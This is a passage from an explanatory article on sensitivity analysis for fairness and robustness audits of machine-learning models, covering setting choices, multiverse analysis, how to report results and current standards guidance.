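The basic method gave nearly five times as many correct conclusions, but it raised the share of wrong conclusions from 3.7% to 10.3%. An organisation that wanted a definite verdict could get one more often by switching to the basic method, without collecting more data.

In these 2,000 audits, the basic method gave more correct and more incorrect conclusions at all four tolerances tested, from 0.1 to 1 point. The comparison was less stable in the wider set of simulations, which Ceross and Zhu divided into 138 groups by simulation setting, update policy, type of error rate and sample size. In 59 of these groups, moving the tolerance away from 0.5 points reversed which method gave more correct conclusions.

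The tolerance has this effect because it changes the right answer as well as the auditor's conclusion. In one set of 20 simulated update histories, raising it from 0.1 to 1 point moved 7 true changes from "reduction" or "increase" to "negligible". In the 2,000 audits, the same increase cut the basic method's errors from 53 to 33 but raised the share of its conclusions that were wrong from 9.2% to 11.8%. Ceross and Zhu disclose all of this, label the tolerance comparison as retrospective and advise auditors to fix the tolerance before seeing the results.

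They also show that an interval can miss the true change and still lead to the right conclusion. In one simulation, the original model had no gap and the updated model had a gap of 5 points. Sampling error makes the estimated size of a zero gap positive on average, so the audit subtracted too much and estimated the change at about +3 points on average instead of +5. Only 12% of the percentile intervals contained the true value, but 58% of the audits correctly found an increase, and none reached a wrong conclusion.

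In an audit using real census data, the verdict depended on a different setting, the weight given to each record. Ceross and Zhu compared false-positive rates for Black and white people in a model that predicted employment. Updating the model reduced the average gap by 0.69 points when every record counted equally, but the same predictions showed a 0.53-point increase when each record counted for the number of people it represented. Under both weightings, updating raised the false-positive rate for Black people, so they were not better off even when the gap appeared to shrink. These figures have no confidence intervals, and Ceross and Zhu do not present them as national estimates.

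### Twenty-eight scores for one model

In an earlier study, *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) showed how far the choice of people and groups can move a fairness score. They trained models to predict which low-income Americans have public health insurance. For each racial group, they calculated the share of insured people whom the model identified and the share of uninsured people whom it wrongly marked as insured. The fairness score is the larger of the differences between groups in these two rates, from 0 for equal rates to 1 for the greatest possible difference.

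They evaluated each finished model in 28 ways by combining three choices:

- comparing every racial group separately, or white people with everyone else (2 options);
- keeping in the test data the groups that some models had not seen in training, or leaving them out (2 options);
- testing on everyone or on one of six subsets, such as Los Angeles residents or US citizens (7 options).

For 94.51% of the models, the highest and lowest of the 28 scores were at least 0.9 apart. For 5.80%, the scores covered the full range from 0 to 1. A model with typical variation scored 0.638 in the standard evaluation but a perfect 0 in another. Simson and colleagues use the term "fairness hacking" for choosing among such evaluations to make a discriminating model look fair. They compare it to p-hacking, in which researchers vary an analysis until a result becomes statistically significant. Other researchers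 had used the same term for choosing among fairness measures, but here the measure stayed the same and only the people and the grouping changed.

The 28 evaluations are not equally reasonable, and Simson and colleagues strongly discourage leaving out minority groups. Small group sizes probably explain part of the spread too. The smallest racial category made up about 0.01% of the training data, so a single city might have only a few people in it, and the model could easily be right about all of them or none. Comparing every group separately then picks out the largest difference between any two groups. A rule like RISED's might have classed many of these scores as inconclusive.

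The study covers one prediction task, and Simson and colleagues do not claim that the same choices matter as much elsewhere. They varied the evaluation deliberately, so they had no hidden setting to disclose. As a safeguard, they propose publishing the scores from every combination of choices, an approach known as multiverse analysis.

### An audit that changes while the predictions stay the same

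Some fairness audits compare each person with similar people. For each loan applicant, the auditor might find the ten applicants with the most similar records and count how many received the same decision. Maity (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits*, points out that small errors in the records can change which ten applicants are selected. The audit score can then change even if the model's decisions stay the same.

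Maity gives a condition under which this can't happen. Suppose an applicant's tenth-nearest neighbour is at a distance of 1.00 and the eleventh at 1.10, a gap of 0.10. If errors can move every record by up to ε, the distance between any two records can change by up to 2ε, because both can move. In the worst case, the tenth neighbour moves 2ε farther away and the eleventh comes 2ε closer, which shrinks the gap by 4ε. The ten neighbours therefore stay the same if

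gap > 4ε.

In this example, the guarantee holds for any ε below 0.025. The gap plays the same role as the margin in a flip audit. When many records are alike, the tenth and eleventh neighbours can be equally far away, in which case the gap is zero and the condition guarantees nothing.

When neighbours do change, the effect depends on how many change. With ten neighbours, replacing one can change the share with the same decision by at most 0.1. Maity's general bound gives 0.2, because it counts both the neighbour who leaves and the one who arrives. Maity defines audit volatility as the average size of the change in people's scores over many random perturbations. It ignores the direction of each change, so it can be high even if gains and losses leave the average score almost unchanged.

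Maity tested these results on income, bank-marketing and criminal-justice records, with ten neighbours and 30 random perturbations at each setting. At ε = 0.05, a gap can in theory shrink by up to 0.20, but the largest reduction was between 0.025 and 0.047, depending on the data set. Random errors rarely move all three records in the most harmful directions, so many neighbourhoods will stay unchanged under errors larger than the condition allows. The criminal-justice records had the smallest reduction but the least stable neighbourhoods because their gaps started out smaller, so an auditor can't judge from ε alone whether an error is small enough.

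Perturbation size is the main setting here, and its effect is the paper's stated subject. Maity applies no pass mark, so the experiments show unstable scores rather than reversed verdicts. Volatility also depended on how the auditor combined the ten comparisons. Scores that used the median neighbour were less volatile than scores that used only the worst one, because a single new neighbour can completely change a worst-neighbour score.

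## Why a finding that survives the grid is more credible

A loan model may pass an audit because its decisions are stable, or because the auditor used a band and a perturbation size at which an unstable model would also pass. An auditor who tests only one setting can't tell which explanation is right. If the model passes at every reasonable setting, the choice of setting no longer explains the result.

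### Three ways to obtain a pass

How credible a pass is depends on how the auditor came to report it. For illustration, take a grid of nine cells and two kinds of model. A stable model has a true flip rate below the pass mark in all nine cells, and a fragile model in only three. For simplicity, assume that a model always passes in cells where its true flip rate is below the mark, and passes through sampling luck 5% of the time in any other cell.

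The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of the reported result if the model is stable, divided by its probability if the model is fragile.

| Reported result | Probability if stable | Probability if fragile | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass in one cell picked at random | 100% | 37% | 2.7 to 1 |
| Pass in one cell picked after seeing all nine | 100% | 100% | 1 to 1 |
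| Pass in all nine cells | 100% | at most 5% | at least 20 to 1 |

A fragile model passes in a randomly chosen cell with probability (3 + 6 × 0.05)/9, or about 37%. But an auditor who looks at all nine cells first can always find a pass to report, so a reported pass gives no information about the model. To pass everywhere, a fragile model must pass by chance in all six cells where it should fail, which happens at most 5% of the time.

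Suppose only one model in five is stable. A pass in a randomly chosen cell raises the probability that a model is stable from 20% to 41%, and passes in all nine cells raise it to at least 83%. A pass in a cell the auditor picked after seeing the results leaves it at 20%. Such a pass may even be evidence against stability, because an auditor with nine passes has a good reason to publish all of them. If half of such auditors would do so, a fragile model is twice as likely as a stable one to lead to a report of a single picked cell, and the probability of stability falls to 11%.

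An auditor who names the main cell in advance can't pick a favorable one after seeing the results, but the choice of cell still matters. Nearly every fragile model would pass with the widest band and the smallest income errors, so a pass there is weak evidence even if the auditor chose that cell beforehand.

### Agreement between imperfect models

Population biologists discussed a similar problem in the 1960s. Every mathematical model of a species contains false simplifications, and a result may come from those simplifications rather than from the biology. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) recommended treating the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways but share one biological assumption. If the models gave similar results, he called the shared result "robust", meaning relatively free of the details of any one model.

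One of Levins's examples is the claim that species in uncertain environments evolve to tolerate a broad range of conditions. A model with two distinct habitats and a model with a continuous range of conditions both support it. Both ignore genetics, so Levins added a third model with one gene in two variants, which also supported the claim.

Levins also describes a fragile result, that species able to multiply quickly have smaller populations on average. Two quite different sets of equations imply it, but they agree because in both, a high growth rate also makes an overcrowded population crash faster, which may not be true of real species. The result can reverse if predators remove a fixed share p of the population. In the simpler model, the population then settles at K × (1 − p/r), where K is the number the environment can support and r is the growth rate. With K = 1,000 and p = 0.1, a growth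 rate of 0.2 gives 500 animals and a growth rate of 0.5 gives 800.

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, extended the idea to measurements, experiments and theories. If m independent methods each have a probability p of being wrong, the probability that all are wrong is pᵐ, so three methods that are each wrong 10% of the time are all wrong 0.1% of the time. The calculation depends on independence, and Wimsatt warns of "illusory robustness" when people wrongly assume it.

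Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, imagines stepping on several bathroom scales from different manufacturers, all of which show 300 pounds. The reading is probably right, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if the scales were all wrong by the same amount for different reasons. Their agreement would be much weaker evidence if they had a common fault.

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that Levins's method requires the models to share an assumption, so they cannot be independent. If that assumption is false, the models may all agree on a false result. Orzack and Sober concluded that the idea of robustness "lacks proper definition" (quoted in Bycroft 2010, *Going Outside the Model*).

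The objection applies to a grid of band widths and perturbation sizes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the bank's software silently restores every altered income before the model sees it. No decision would then flip, and a fragile model would pass in all nine cells. The probability that a fragile model passes the whole grid therefore rises from 5% to 14.5% (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05), and the likelihood ratio falls from 20 to about 7. Adding cells can reduce the chance that a fragile model passes through sampling luck, but it can't raise the ratio above 10, because every new cell uses the same software.

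### What a new cell can rule out

Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that independence is the wrong requirement. His main example is the botanist Robert Brown, who in 1827 saw pollen grains moving in water. Brown tried pollen from other plants in case the motion came from the unusual shape of the first pollen, and powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, in case it came from a vital force in living matter. The particles moved every time, and physicists later attributed the motion to moving molecules in the liquid.

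Brown's experiments were far from independent. They used much the same method, so a fault in it could have misled him every time. Each one still helped because it could have shown a rival explanation to be wrong. If a vital force had caused the motion, the mineral dust should have stayed still, but it moved too.

On Schupbach's account, a new check supports a hypothesis when the hypothesis strongly predicts the same result again and a surviving rival explanation strongly predicts a different one. When the two explanations exclude each other, ruling out the rival adds more support if it was plausible to begin with and fitted the earlier results well, and almost none if nobody believed it.

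An example shows how an auditor can judge new cells. Suppose that after a pass in the main cell, there is a 40% chance that the loan model is stable under realistic errors, a 30% chance that it passed because the band was full of easy cases, and a 20% chance that it passed because the income errors were too small. There is also a 5% chance that the model has trouble with other kinds of error, and a 5% chance of something else, such as a software fault. For simplicity, suppose also that these explanations are mutually exclusive and that each relevant check completely rules out the explanation it targets.

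| Next check that the model passes | Explanation ruled out | Chance that the model is stable |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | none | 40% |
| Narrower band | too many easy cases | 57% |
| Even narrower band | none of those remaining | 57% |
| Larger income errors | errors too small | 80% |
| Errors in employment history | trouble with other kinds of error | 89% |

Narrowing the band a second time adds nothing here because the first narrowing already ruled out the same explanation. It would help if the auditor suspected a cluster of unstable decisions very close to the cutoff. No combination of τ and ε can raise the figure above 80%, because every cell in the grid uses income errors and the same software. At that point, testing a different kind of error is more useful than adding a tenth or twentieth cell.

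Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts Schupbach's account for experiments like Brown's but argues that it fails for many comparisons between scientific models. Suppose several models of an epidemic all predict that a treatment programme will end it. The programme's success in the real world can't by itself explain why the models agree. We also have to claim that the models are adequate for the question, and that claim is hard to defend when their assumptions are incompatible.

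In a flip audit, the auditor runs the actual loan model with simulated income errors, so a pass throughout the grid is direct evidence that the model tolerates random errors of up to 4%. The result applies to the bank's paperwork only if real mistakes resemble the simulated ones. Some real mistakes can be much larger, such as the 90% error a clerk makes by typing $4,500 instead of $45,000.

A robust result can also remain improbable. The philosopher Lehtinen argues that when agreement between derivations supports a result, it strengthens the result's indirect links to evidence rather than giving it a high absolute probability. In the likelihood example, if only one model in a hundred were stable, a complete set of passes would provide 20 to 1 evidence for stability but leave its probability at about 17%.

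### Nine cells are far fewer than nine tests

The nine cells overlap, so they provide far less evidence than nine independent tests. If each pair of estimates has a correlation of 0.7, the average of all nine is about as precise as the average of 1.4 independent estimates (9/(1 + 8 × 0.7)).

If the simple account of margins and shifts holds, a finding that clearly passes with the narrowest band and the largest errors should also pass in the other eight cells. Testing those cells is still useful for finding where the account fails.

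Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) ran closely related checks in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*. They put 861 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays to a version of the medical model MedGemma, with about five rewordings of each. For 114 questions, at least one rewording flipped the answer. They measured how well the model's uncertainty about the original question predicted which answers would flip. For yes-or-no answers, ranking questions by their uncertainty measure is equivalent to ranking them by the size of the margin.

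Some rewordings changed the question's meaning. "Is there fluid?" and "Can you rule out fluid?" should get opposite answers, so a flip between them may be correct. Sadanandan and Behzadan therefore repeated the analysis with two stricter definitions of a flip. The AUROC in the last column is the chance that a randomly chosen question that flipped had higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

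| Rewordings that count | Number of rewordings | Questions that flipped | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4,251 | 114 | 0.823 |
| Those that keep the type of question | 3,501 | 107 | 0.827 |
| Those that also avoid negation | 3,394 | 104 | 0.826 |

The AUROC barely changed, but it could not have changed much, because the definitions are nested and the strictest one reclassified only 10 of the 114 questions. If those ten had been the most uncertain of all, the AUROC would have fallen to about 0.80, and if they had been the least uncertain, it would have risen to about 0.90. Uncertainty would have looked like a useful predictor in either case. Sadanandan and Behzadan also note that the three confidence intervals overlap, but this is almost guaranteed when the analyses share the same questions and answers.

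The count of flips is more informative than the agreement between the three AUROCs. Even without the suspect rewordings, 104 questions flipped, so changed meanings did not cause most of the instability. This conclusion depends on the automatic rules that labelled the rewordings, and only 28 of the 861 questions have a rewording that somebody reviewed individually. If the rules missed many changes of meaning, both stricter definitions would contain the same mistake.

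Other checks in the study were better able to expose a problem. The AUROC was 0.821 on 196 questions from another collection of X-rays, and averaged 0.828 across five separately trained versions of MedGemma. A fine-tuned version of a different model, LLaVA-RAD, reached 0.83. The link is therefore unlikely to be specific to one trained model or one collection of images. However, all these checks use rewordings from the same bank, which a language model wrote, so testing independently written questions would be a more valuable next step than adding a fourth definition of a flip.

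### From fragile inferences to the multiverse

Economists and psychologists developed systematic grids because a single data set can support several reasonable analyses. In 1985 the economist Edward Leamer proposed choosing a neighbourhood of alternative assumptions and reporting the whole range of conclusions they produce. A conclusion is sturdy if the neighbourhood is wide enough to be credible and the range of conclusions is narrow enough to be useful. If only a very narrow set of assumptions gives a useful answer, the inference is too fragile to believe. Leamer wanted the alternatives to include different equations, error distributions and measurement problems, but according to *Robustness*, a later chapter on such tests, most of his followers varied only which explanatory variables they included.

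In an audit, meeting one of Leamer's two conditions makes the other harder to meet. A grid with bands from 0.049 to 0.051 would almost always give a consistent verdict, but it would not reassure anyone who doubted the choice of 0.05. Widening the range to 0.001 to 0.5 would address that doubt, but the verdict would rarely be consistent.

Psychologists call this approach multiverse analysis, after a 2016 paper by Steegen and colleagues. They re-examined a disputed claim that women's political preferences change with the menstrual cycle in ways that depend on whether they are single. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (Bell, Kampman and colleagues, 2022) describes how Steegen and colleagues repeated the analysis with every combination of reasonable choices about the data. The effect depended heavily on those choices, especially on who counted as single.

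Specification curve analysis, which Simonsohn and colleagues published in 2020, adds a graph and a statistical test. Researchers list the specifications (complete sets of analytical choices) that are justified, valid and not redundant. They then plot the results with the choices behind them, so readers can see which choices matter. They also test all the specifications jointly. One claim that failed such an analysis, according to *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026), is that hurricanes with feminine names cause more damage than those with masculine names.

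Linde and colleagues also reanalysed a study of whether news outlets cover China more when their country trades more with it. They varied six decisions, such as the search words and the statistical model, which gave 144 combinations. The estimated relationship was positive in all of them, so its direction survived the whole grid. In some combinations, however, the 95% interval included zero, so the data did not always rule out a zero effect. An auditor may likewise find that model A flips less often than model B at every setting, even if neither model passes at all of them.

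Bell and colleagues brought the method to machine learning, using it to examine a disagreement over two procedures for training neural networks, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam. An earlier paper had reported that SGD gave better results, but two replications found that the advantage vanished after tuning a small constant in Adam's formula. Bell and colleagues trained an image classifier at 96 combinations of this constant and the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. SGD did better over a wide range of learning rates, but Adam did better below about 0.001 and, less certainly, at the highest rates. The learning rate explained almost all of the variation and the constant almost none.

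In their second experiment, they varied the learning rate together with the batch size, the number of examples in each training step. Each setting alone correlated only weakly with accuracy on new images. But on two of the three data sets, accuracy stayed high as long as both settings increased together, much as the band flip rate stays the same when τ and σ double together. Someone who varied one setting at a time could have missed this.

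### Padded grids

A larger grid can be less informative if its extra cells are poorly chosen. With a pass mark of 25%, the old loan model passes in six of its nine cells under the simple formula. Its developer could add bands of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, which would contain mostly clear decisions. The model would pass in all nine new cells, raising its score from 6 of 9 to 15 of 18. A critic could instead add income errors of up to 20%, 30% and 40%. The model would fail in all nine of those cells, lowering its score to 6 of 18.

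The share of cells that pass is not the probability that the model is stable. In *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, Saraceno and Calcagnì (2026) do not assume that how often a result appears among specifications has a direct probabilistic meaning, because researchers choose the specifications instead of sampling them at random. They also note that a full grid may contain invalid or redundant combinations, which researchers should leave out.

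Their framework also requires every specification to estimate the same quantity, or at least comparable ones. Band flip rates with different values of τ don't estimate the same quantity, because they describe different groups of applicants. If the rates in three bands are 34%, 22% and 12%, an auditor can still ask whether each is below 25%, but averaging them or treating their spread as a margin of error would make little sense.

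Agreement among many regressions does not make up for an important variable that all of them leave out. In 1997 the economist Xavier Sala-i-Martin published results from two million regressions, each with three fixed control variables and three others drawn from a set of nearly 60. According to The Incidental Economist, Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke asked whether these were the right controls and whether six were enough.

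Linde and colleagues advise researchers to filter out implausible combinations and, when computing power is limited, to focus on the most important ones. Because this selection can itself favour a result, they recommend registering it in advance.

### When a finding holds only at some settings

A failure in an unreasonable cell doesn't refute a claim about reasonable cells. Suppose the bank says its model is stable under clerical errors, and a critic shows that many decisions flip when incomes are wrong by 50%. Errors that large can change the right decision, so stable and fragile models would both fail in this cell, and the likelihood ratio for the failure is close to 1 to 1.

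The bank needs a reason for excluding the cell, and that reason can't depend on the result. If its records show that clerical errors rarely exceed 2%, it has grounds to exclude the 50% cell whether the model passed or failed there. But if the records include many errors of 4%, a failure at 4% counts against the claim.

In *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, Bell and Kampman (2021) argue that a result which holds for only some reasonable choices isn't robust. They add that registering one analysis in advance doesn't solve this, because the conclusion still depends on a single set of choices. But a result that isn't robust over the whole grid may still be true over part of it. The later comparison of SGD and Adam is useful because it identifies the learning rates at which each does better. In the same way, a loan model that passes with errors of up to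 2% and fails at 4% may suit a bank that checks every payslip but not one that accepts applicants' own figures.

Whether a limited finding is useful depends on what the settings represent. Perturbation size represents the size of errors in real applications, so a result that holds only for small errors can still be true of banks with accurate records. Other settings are only part of the measurement method. Schupbach recalls that early electron microscopes showed bag-shaped structures, called mesosomes, inside bacteria. They appeared only when biologists prepared the samples in certain ways, and biologists concluded that the preparation had created them. Similarly, if a network looks robust after a 10-step search for harmful perturbations but not after a 100-step search, the shorter search missed perturbations that were there all along.

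## Reporting the sensitivity and judging someone else's report

A finding that holds only at some settings is useful only to readers who know which settings. The auditor therefore needs to report results for the whole grid of band widths and perturbation sizes, with enough of the audit's history for readers to judge whether anyone chose the settings to suit the result.

### What the report contains

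For the old loan model, the entries might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 25% of borderline decisions flip |
| Main cell, with the reason | τ = 0.05, because loan officers already review that range; income errors of up to 2%, a realistic clerical error |
| When the auditor fixed the settings | Pass mark, bands and error sizes on 3 March; first perturbed run on 10 March |
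| Results | All nine cells with counts and intervals, and the number of flips between two unperturbed runs |
| Frontier | The rate falls below 25% at τ = 0.022, 0.044 and 0.088 for errors of up to 1%, 2% and 4% |
| Cells left out | Errors of up to 50%, because they can change the right decision |
| Changes to the plan | 12 March, after the first results: replaced two duplicate applications; no verdict changed |

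The dates are more convincing if someone else can check them, for example because the auditor sent the plan to the bank before the first run.

The entry for omitted cells is easy to neglect. In *Paths Explored, Paths Omitted, Paths Obscured*, Liu, Althoff and Heer (2020) interviewed researchers from nine published studies about analyses they had tried but not reported. Some had dropped results that were not significant or did not fit their theory. One kept an analysis partly because "five out of seven" sounded stronger than "four out of six". Others thought the omitted method was incorrect, gave way to co-authors, or saw no point in reporting a second analysis with much the same result as the first. The interviewees were few and mostly junior, so the study can't show how common each reason is.

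The report should include grid cells with similar results, because the cells that agree are the evidence for how far the claim extends. If the auditor thinks a cell is invalid, the report should explain why so that readers can disagree.

### One result in three wordings

These are the old loan model's results. Cells not covered in earlier examples use the simple formula. Each cell gives the number of flips, the band flip rate and its 95% interval. The main cell is in bold.

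| | Errors up to 1% | Errors up to 2% | Errors up to 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.025 (50 applications) | 11, 22% (13–35%) | 17, 34% (22–48%) | 21, 42% (29–56%) |
| τ = 0.05 (100 applications) | 12, 12% (7–20%) | **22, 22% (15–31%)** | 34, 34% (25.5–44%) |
| τ = 0.10 (200 applications) | 12, 6% (3–10%) | 24, 12% (8–17%) | 46, 23% (18–29%) |

A developer could write, "When applicants' incomes were slightly wrong, only 6% of borderline decisions flipped." That is true of the bottom-left cell, which has the widest band and the smallest errors. A reader could not tell from it that the rate is 42% in the opposite corner, which has the narrowest band and the largest errors.

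A vaguer version is "Results were broadly robust to the choice of settings." The developer could defend this sentence because the estimate is below 25% in six of the nine cells, but a critic could use the same table to dispute it. The sentence also doesn't help a bank whose records contain 4% errors work out how the results apply to its data.

A precise version is longer:

"With income errors of up to 2%, 22 of the 100 decisions within τ = 0.05 of the cutoff flipped (95% interval 15% to 31%), so we cannot say whether the true rate is below 25%. The rate was clearly below 25% for errors of up to 1% with τ = 0.05 or 0.10, and for errors of up to 2% with τ = 0.10. For errors of up to 4%, it was above 25% with τ = 0.025 and 0.05. The other three combinations were inconclusive."

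The report should also say that each interval covers one cell and is not adjusted for the nine comparisons. With the Bonferroni correction, the three clear passes remain significant but the two failures do not. The stronger failure, with 21 flips in 50 applications, has a p-value of 0.63%, just above the corrected limit of 0.56%.

### Why the counts matter

With errors of up to 1%, widening the band from 0.05 to 0.10 halves the flip rate from 12% to 6%. The counts show that the same 12 decisions flipped in both cases and the wider band only added 100 applications that did not flip. Equal rates can also rest on different amounts of evidence. The rate of 34% appears twice in the table, but 17 flips among 50 applications are inconclusive, while 34 among 100 give an interval above 25%.

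The nine rates average 23%, which looks like a pass even though the cells cover different groups of applicants. *The role of e-values in multiverse analysis* (2026) recommends reporting a separate estimate for each combination of choices and correcting for the number of comparisons. It accepts an average only when the combinations are interchangeable, and acknowledges that the correction makes small effects harder to detect.

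### Three ways to draw the grid

A heat map is the table above with a colour for each flip rate. It works well when both settings have a natural order, and the auditor can draw the breakdown frontier across it as a line. The colours don't show that one row has 50 applications and another has 200, so the auditor still needs to print the counts in the cells.

The auditor can also plot the flip rate against τ, with one curve for each error size and a horizontal line at the pass mark. The points where the curves cross that line form the breakdown frontier, and the curves would show whether a model passes, fails and passes again between the planned widths. Shading can show the intervals, but the plot becomes hard to read with more than about five error sizes.

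A specification curve sorts the results from lowest to highest, here 6%, 12%, 12%, 22%, 22%, 23%, 34%, 34% and 42%, and marks below each result the settings that produced it. It works well for choices without a natural order, such as the kind of typing error or the rule for extracting an answer. For the loan grid it is the weakest of the three displays, because sorting separates neighbouring cells and hides the frontier.

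Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Path Maps*, tested whether a specification curve changes what readers conclude. They asked 48 people with some statistical training for their beliefs about a research question before and after seeing analyses of it. Each person saw a single extreme result in one task and three or nine results, including the extremes, in the other. People moved 0.28 less towards the extreme result when they saw several results, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the extreme result) to 1 (adopting it completely). They also spent over two minutes longer on that display and found it more demanding.

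Showing nine results instead of three lowered the weight by only another 0.08, with an interval from a fall of 0.25 to a rise of 0.10. A summary page might therefore work nearly as well if it showed only the main cell, the lowest and the highest, provided the full grid follows. The participants came from one university's networks and judged data analyses, so the result may not apply to bank managers reading an audit.

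Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn, partly crediting a 2021 paper by Del Giudice and Gangestad, that too many or poorly justified alternatives can overwhelm readers and hide meaningful effects. Their own experiment did not test this. Linde and colleagues describe a recent dispute in which Auspurg criticised a large analysis by Ganslmeier and Vlandas for overstating uncertainty because most of its combinations were inferior. An auditor can guard against the same criticism, and against suspicion of padding the grid, by giving a reason for every row and column.

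### Which setting matters most

Readers of a large grid may want to know which decision to argue about first. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) proposes DECIDE, a method that ranks decisions by how much each one changes the result. It groups results that differ only in a single decision, measures the spread within each group, and summarises the spreads.

In the loan grid, the auditor measures the effect of τ by comparing the flip rates down each column. With errors of up to 1%, the flip rate ranges from 6% to 22%, a spread of 16 points. The other columns have spreads of 22 and 19 points, so the average is 19. The auditor measures the effect of error size by comparing the rates along each row, where the spreads are 20, 22 and 17 points and the average is 19.7. The two settings matter about equally, as expected if the flip rate depends on the ratio of τ to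 σ.

The ranking depends on the outcome the auditor chooses. If the auditor measures the number of flips instead of the flip rate, the average spread is 11 for τ and 22 for the error size. The ranking also depends on which options are in the grid, a limitation Rewolinski and colleagues acknowledge. Adding one more band, τ = 0.20, with predicted flip rates of 3%, 6% and 12%, raises the score for τ to 25.7 points and lowers the score for error size to 17. A developer could use these choices to make either setting look decisive.

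An analyst can also average the results for each option first and then measure the spread. This misses decisions that raise the result in some combinations and lower it in others. The data on hurricane names had 1,728 combinations of seven decisions. Whether to take the logarithm of storm damage ranked third under the original order of steps but last when averaging came first, because it mattered almost entirely in combination with other choices.

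Averages can also hide rare failures. Rewolinski and colleagues constructed an example with 4,096 combinations of twelve decisions, in which one decision cut accuracy by 30 points in 32 combinations and had no effect in the rest. That decision ranked last by average variance but first by largest spread. An auditor worried about rare, severe failures should therefore report the largest spread as well.

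### What current guidance asks for

The most detailed proposal is by Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*. They drew 43 requirements from 74 academic studies, asked 128 practitioners to rate them, and added one more in response to comments. Several bear directly on the choice of settings:

- The audit should define its claim, the disturbances it covers and its exclusions, with reasons.
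- The auditor should fit perturbations, thresholds and tests to the field where the system operates.
- The auditor should state which settings the testing tool used and why, and explain any departure from the defaults.
- The report should cover the methods, evidence, findings, limitations and test conditions.

About 87% of the practitioners agreed with the documentation requirement. But 81% of the sample had at most three years' experience of assessing or auditing robustness, and nobody has yet tested the requirements in real audits. None of the 44 requirements sets a band width or a perturbation size, or makes the auditor repeat the test at other settings, so an auditor could satisfy all four points above with a single well-documented cell.

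Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently and have an "appropriate" level of robustness, but it doesn't specify a band width, perturbation size or permitted flip rate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that the Act makes some of its ethical principles legally binding for these systems. Providers who breach their obligations can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Owotogbe and colleagues. To make the robustness requirement less open to interpretation, *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) proposes a shared repository of assessment methods that providers could extend.

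European standards are supposed to supply the detail, but the one on robustness is at an early stage. The guideline from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, cites draft standard prEN 18229-2 for accuracy and robustness. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page now lists that part under the title "Transparency". Robustness has moved to a new Part 5, and the *AI trustworthiness framework* entry from DIN, the German standards body, gives the project's start date as 4 August 2026. For now, European auditors have no harmonised standard to consult on band width or perturbation size.

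In December 2025, the International Organization for Standardization circulated a draft standard on statistical tests of neural networks, ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, that goes further (ISO, 2025). It recommends that developers describe and justify the type, variability and intensity of the perturbations, and it requires them to define and justify thresholds before the validation stage. Developers who divide the test data into regions must justify the division so that it doesn't skew the evaluation, and a borderline band would probably count as such a region. The draft also requires tests of meaningful combinations of perturbations. Its requirements for these stages set no numerical value for band width or perturbation size, so a developer could comply with either τ = 0.05 or τ = 0.10 by justifying the choice.

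The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers voluntary guidance. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) introduces a draft on testing language models and acknowledges that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge". Its *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a four-stage method for organisations to design assessments for their own needs, so they still have to choose the settings. Owotogbe and colleagues likewise conclude that NIST's older risk management framework does not specify how to run a robustness audit. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes interpretation of results and adversarial testing from its guide to automated evaluations.

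### Checking a report with a single setting

Suppose a software vendor tells the bank: "We tested income errors of up to 2%. Of the decisions within 0.10 of the cutoff, 12% flipped, which is below our limit of 15%." The bank has no grid, but it can still test the claim in several ways.

The band width of 0.10 is a round number, and the vendor doesn't explain it. If applications lie evenly across the band, halving its width leaves half as many applications and no more than the original number of flips, so the flip rate can at most double, to 24%. The simple formula gives 23%. The vendor's pass could therefore depend on the choice of 0.10, and the bank should ask for the result at 0.05. A good reason for the wider band, such as an existing review policy, would justify using 0.10.

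The vendor also left out the denominator. The 95% interval is 8% to 17% if the 12% means 24 flips among 200 applications, but 4% to 30% if it means 3 among 25.

In either case the interval includes the 15% limit, so the result is too close to the limit for a firm verdict. A small change of setting would also matter, because by the simple formula, narrowing the band from 0.10 to 0.08 would raise the rate to about 15%.

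The bank should then ask how the vendor trained the model. If the training data included artificial income errors of up to 2%, the model may be stable at 2% but much less stable at 3%. Testing at 2% is reasonable if real errors rarely exceed that, but the bank should still ask for a result at a larger size.

Finally, the bank can ask for the scores. A refusal is not evidence of a bad model, since the vendor may have to protect applicants' privacy. But the vendor can release a table of counts without identifying anyone:

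| Distance from the cutoff | Applications | Flips with errors up to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.025 | 50 | 17 |
| 0.025 to 0.05 | 50 | 5 |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 100 | 2 |
| More than 0.10 | 800 | 0 |

From these four rows, the bank can calculate the band flip rate at three widths (34%, 22% and 12%), their intervals and the overall rate of 2.4%. If a vendor won't share even these rows, the bank has to take the choice of band on trust.

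### What a reader can recompute

A reader can do more with individual scores than with a table of counts, provided that the file links each application's original score to its score after the perturbation. If the scores are in two unlinked lists and ten approvals become refusals while ten refusals become approvals, both lists contain the same number of approvals, although 20 decisions have flipped.

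| What the auditor releases | What a reader can calculate |
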